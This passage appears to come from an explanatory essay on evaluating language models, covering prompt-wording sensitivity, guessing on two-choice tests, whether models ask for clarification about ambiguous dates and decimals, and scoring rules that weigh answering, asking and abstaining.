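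The size of each effect also depends on which change is made first. The convention contributes 15 points if it is changed first and 19 if second, while the segmentation contributes 6 if first and 10 if second. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), a chemistry paper with the same problem, averages over both orders because neither is more correct. The same method gives 17 points for the convention and 8 for the segmentation here. The paper calls one effect larger only if the gap between the averages exceeds the interaction. Here the gap is 9 points and the interaction is 4, so the convention has the larger effect in either order.

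The audit of MGSM shows an interaction in Bengali, where reading the digits correctly added 3.8 points more with the corrected questions than with the original ones.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) extends the calculation to three changes by subtracting the baseline and the effect of each change alone from the combined result. The number of conditions doubles with each added change, so testing all combinations of the five changes that follow the scoring check would take 32 runs. It is more practical to test each change alone and then combine the two that helped most.

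### How much wording alone changes a score

Stating a convention or rewriting an item changes the wording, which can affect a score by itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes the best-known results, from Sclar and colleagues. Small formatting changes moved the accuracy of Llama-2-13B by up to 76 points and that of GPT-3.5 by up to 56, although the median spread for GPT-3.5 was only 6.4 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) found that changing only the separator between worked examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. The review in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrases can also change which model scores higher.

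Part of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. On a science benchmark, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% with conventional scoring. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The paper reports a 17-point range for these judged scores, but 12 scores with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so the range was probably 1.7 points.

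Scoring error may not explain all of the difference. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, while the judge reads what the model writes. A model's probabilities may depend on the template even if its written answers don't. The results on mathematics problems are easier to interpret because both methods assess written answers. On those problems, the conventional program recognised equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which analysed 140,000 responses from four models, also found that differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on whether a program could extract the answer.

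A model's average score can stay stable across prompt templates even when its results on individual questions change. When people graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, the model's answers to 27% of the questions were right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. An evaluator who keeps rewording a failed question until the model succeeds will therefore find an apparent cause for many failures. It is better to choose the wording in advance and run a few neutral rewordings for comparison. If ambiguous notation caused the failure, stating the convention should help more than the neutral rewordings do.

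### Closed models, guessing and familiar questions

Closed models usually accept only text, so evaluators can't change the segmentation directly. Putting spaces between letters is a partial substitute, but Boman argues that evaluators should describe it as an aid to the model and not as the same text in different tokens. Separators like those of Singh and Strouse are more informative when the evaluator also places them where they shouldn't help. Some tokenizers also aren't public, so Larni and colleagues had to restrict their analysis of token counts to models whose tokenizers are. Evaluators will often be unable to confirm that segmentation caused a closed model's failure, even when it is a plausible cause.

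Guessing raises scores on a two-choice test. If a model knows a share s of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, so a score of 60% means that it knows only 20% of the answers, and 75% means that it knows 50%. When the score rises from 60% to 75%, the share of errors recovered is 37.5% whether it is calculated from accuracy (15/40) or from s (30/80). But half of the items that the model didn't know count as correct in the original score.

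Using only items on which the intended convention and its rival give opposite answers helps to distinguish guessing from a consistent mistake. On these items, a model that guesses will score about 50%, while one that follows the rival convention will score close to zero. If the set also includes items on which the conventions agree, the two models can get similar scores. Llama's 55% on decimals, for example, could have come from either guessing or a consistent mistake.

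A strong preference for one answer can also look like partial ability. In the test by Larni and colleagues, the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 69.75% at identifying English palindromes without worked examples. It correctly classified 96.5% of the ordinary words but only 43% of the palindromes, because it mostly answered no. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups reveals this preference.

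Famous questions are poor test items because a model may have learned their answers. Boman recommends combining real words with invented strings, balancing their lengths and letter counts, and using every item in every condition. A program can generate such items for letters, dates and decimals, and compute the answer key at the same time. The "strawberry" question would then be one of hundreds of items, or be left out.

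### Whether models ask

In normal use, nobody tells the model which convention applies. It has to notice that a question is unclear and then choose a reading or ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, studied both abilities in ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 1,000 general-knowledge questions, 575 of which were labelled ambiguous. Most of the models recognised a majority of the ambiguous questions, often 60% to 80%, when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer, the models nearly always did, and even those most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions.

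Su and Cardie conclude that the models recognise ambiguity without showing it. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence for recognition. A model that labelled everything ambiguous would score 100% on the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie also told the models to answer directly, which discourages clarifying questions. Supplying relevant passages made these questions even rarer.

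Newer models behave similarly when nobody tells them to ask clarifying questions. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with a simulated user who had one particular reading in mind and revealed only what the model asked about or got wrong. It counted wrong assumptions, repeated questions and irrelevant questions. The table gives GPT-5.4's averages per conversation on general-knowledge questions.

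| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the question is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Detailed guidance on when to ask | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling GPT-5.4 to ask questions removed about two-thirds of its wrong assumptions, but the model asked so many unnecessary questions that fewer conversations went smoothly. The detailed guidance worked better, though the researchers had refined it on sample conversations from the same benchmarks, so it may work less well elsewhere.

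GPT-5.4's 31.8% in the first row is weak evidence about its judgement, because it is about the highest score a model can get without asking which reading the user means. The benchmark has 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings, and each reading belongs to a different simulated user. A model that always answers without asking, using a single reading, can satisfy only one user per question, or 31.3% of users. Real users probably favour some readings over others, in which case assuming the most common one would work more often than it does here.

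Choosing what to ask and using the answer may be harder for models than noticing that information is missing. *QuestBench* (2025) required models to pick the question that would supply a missing fact. OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly for 98% and 91% of the problems in two school mathematics sets, but for only 50% of logic problems and 42% of planning problems. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) built a detector that used the hidden states of open models to decide when to ask a simulated user for clarification. It identified underspecified turns far better than chance but didn't reliably improve the final results. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to how models use the clarification they receive.

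### Whether choosing a convention is part of reasoning

Evaluators disagree about whether a model should lose marks for choosing an unintended convention. Some think that working out what someone means, or asking, is part of the task. Su and Cardie, for example, argue that a helpful assistant should bring ambiguity to the user's attention. People manage without an explicit convention for most dates and numbers, and a model that can calculate only after someone has removed every ambiguity would be of limited use.

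The opposing view is that an item with two defensible answers measures nothing, because a model is marked correct only if it happens to choose the one in the answer key. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle similarly argue that many apparent failures reflect unclear questions rather than the model's limits.

Ambiguous notation is less of a problem when the context favours one reading. Asking which number is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, favours reading them as decimals. But if 03/07/2023 appears with no clue to the writer's country, reasoning cannot recover the intended date. Evaluators can measure how ambiguous an item is by asking a sample of its intended readers what it means. If nearly all of them agree, a single answer key is fair.

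Ambiguous items can still show which convention a model uses by default, which is useful to anyone deploying it in another country. They can also test calculation if the answer key includes the answer for each reading. A single right-or-wrong mark isn't enough for either purpose. Running each item with and without the convention stated separates the ability to choose a reading from the ability to calculate. The drop in accuracy when the convention is missing measures how well the model chooses a reading, and the errors that remain when it is stated have other causes.

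Not every item with two readings needs this treatment. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) filtered questions with a prompt that uses a helpful criterion: a question is ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers. By this criterion, comparing 9.12 with 9.11 is not ambiguous, because 9.12 is both the larger decimal and the later version.

### Scoring items that are meant to be ambiguous

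A scoring rule for ambiguous items should make asking for clarification worthwhile only when the meaning is in doubt. Let p be the probability that the model's preferred reading is the intended one, and assume the model calculates correctly once it has the right reading. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses k points. Asking deducts c points, after which the user explains and the model answers correctly.

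- Answering at once has an expected score of p − k(1 − p).
- Asking first has a score of 1 − c.

Asking is better when 1 − c > p − k(1 − p), which simplifies to (1 + k)(1 − p) > c, or p < 1 − c/(1 + k). With k = 3 and c = 0.5, a model should ask if p is below 0.875. The values of p in the table are illustrative.

| Item | p | Answer at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03/07/2023, country unknown | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
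| Which number is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11? | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The same rule thus rewards asking about the date and answering the decimal question immediately. The test has to include clear items, or a model could do well by asking every time. An evaluator might also accept a reply that gives both answers and names the convention for each. This should carry a penalty too, since otherwise a model could raise its score by listing every conceivable reading. Dutta and colleagues increase the penalty for irrelevant questions as the conversation narrows down the possible readings.

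Many tests don't allow a conversation, so a model can only answer or decline, and declining scores 0 points. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and p is the probability of being correct, then answering has a higher expected score than declining when p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(k + 1). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses k = 4, which puts the threshold at 80% confidence. With k = 0, as in ordinary accuracy scores, a guess never lowers the score.

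An evaluator can also start from the desired confidence t and set the penalty to t/(1 − t). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating t in the prompt as a threshold. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, but the paper prints 2. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scale, with 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for declining.

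Models may not follow a rule even if it is fair. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave rules of this kind to 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models more cautious, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 points. The models were responding to the option to abstain and almost ignoring the threshold. An evaluator who sees a model ask about ambiguous dates should therefore vary k and c, and check that the model asks more often when the penalty for mistakes rises and less often when the penalty for questions rises.
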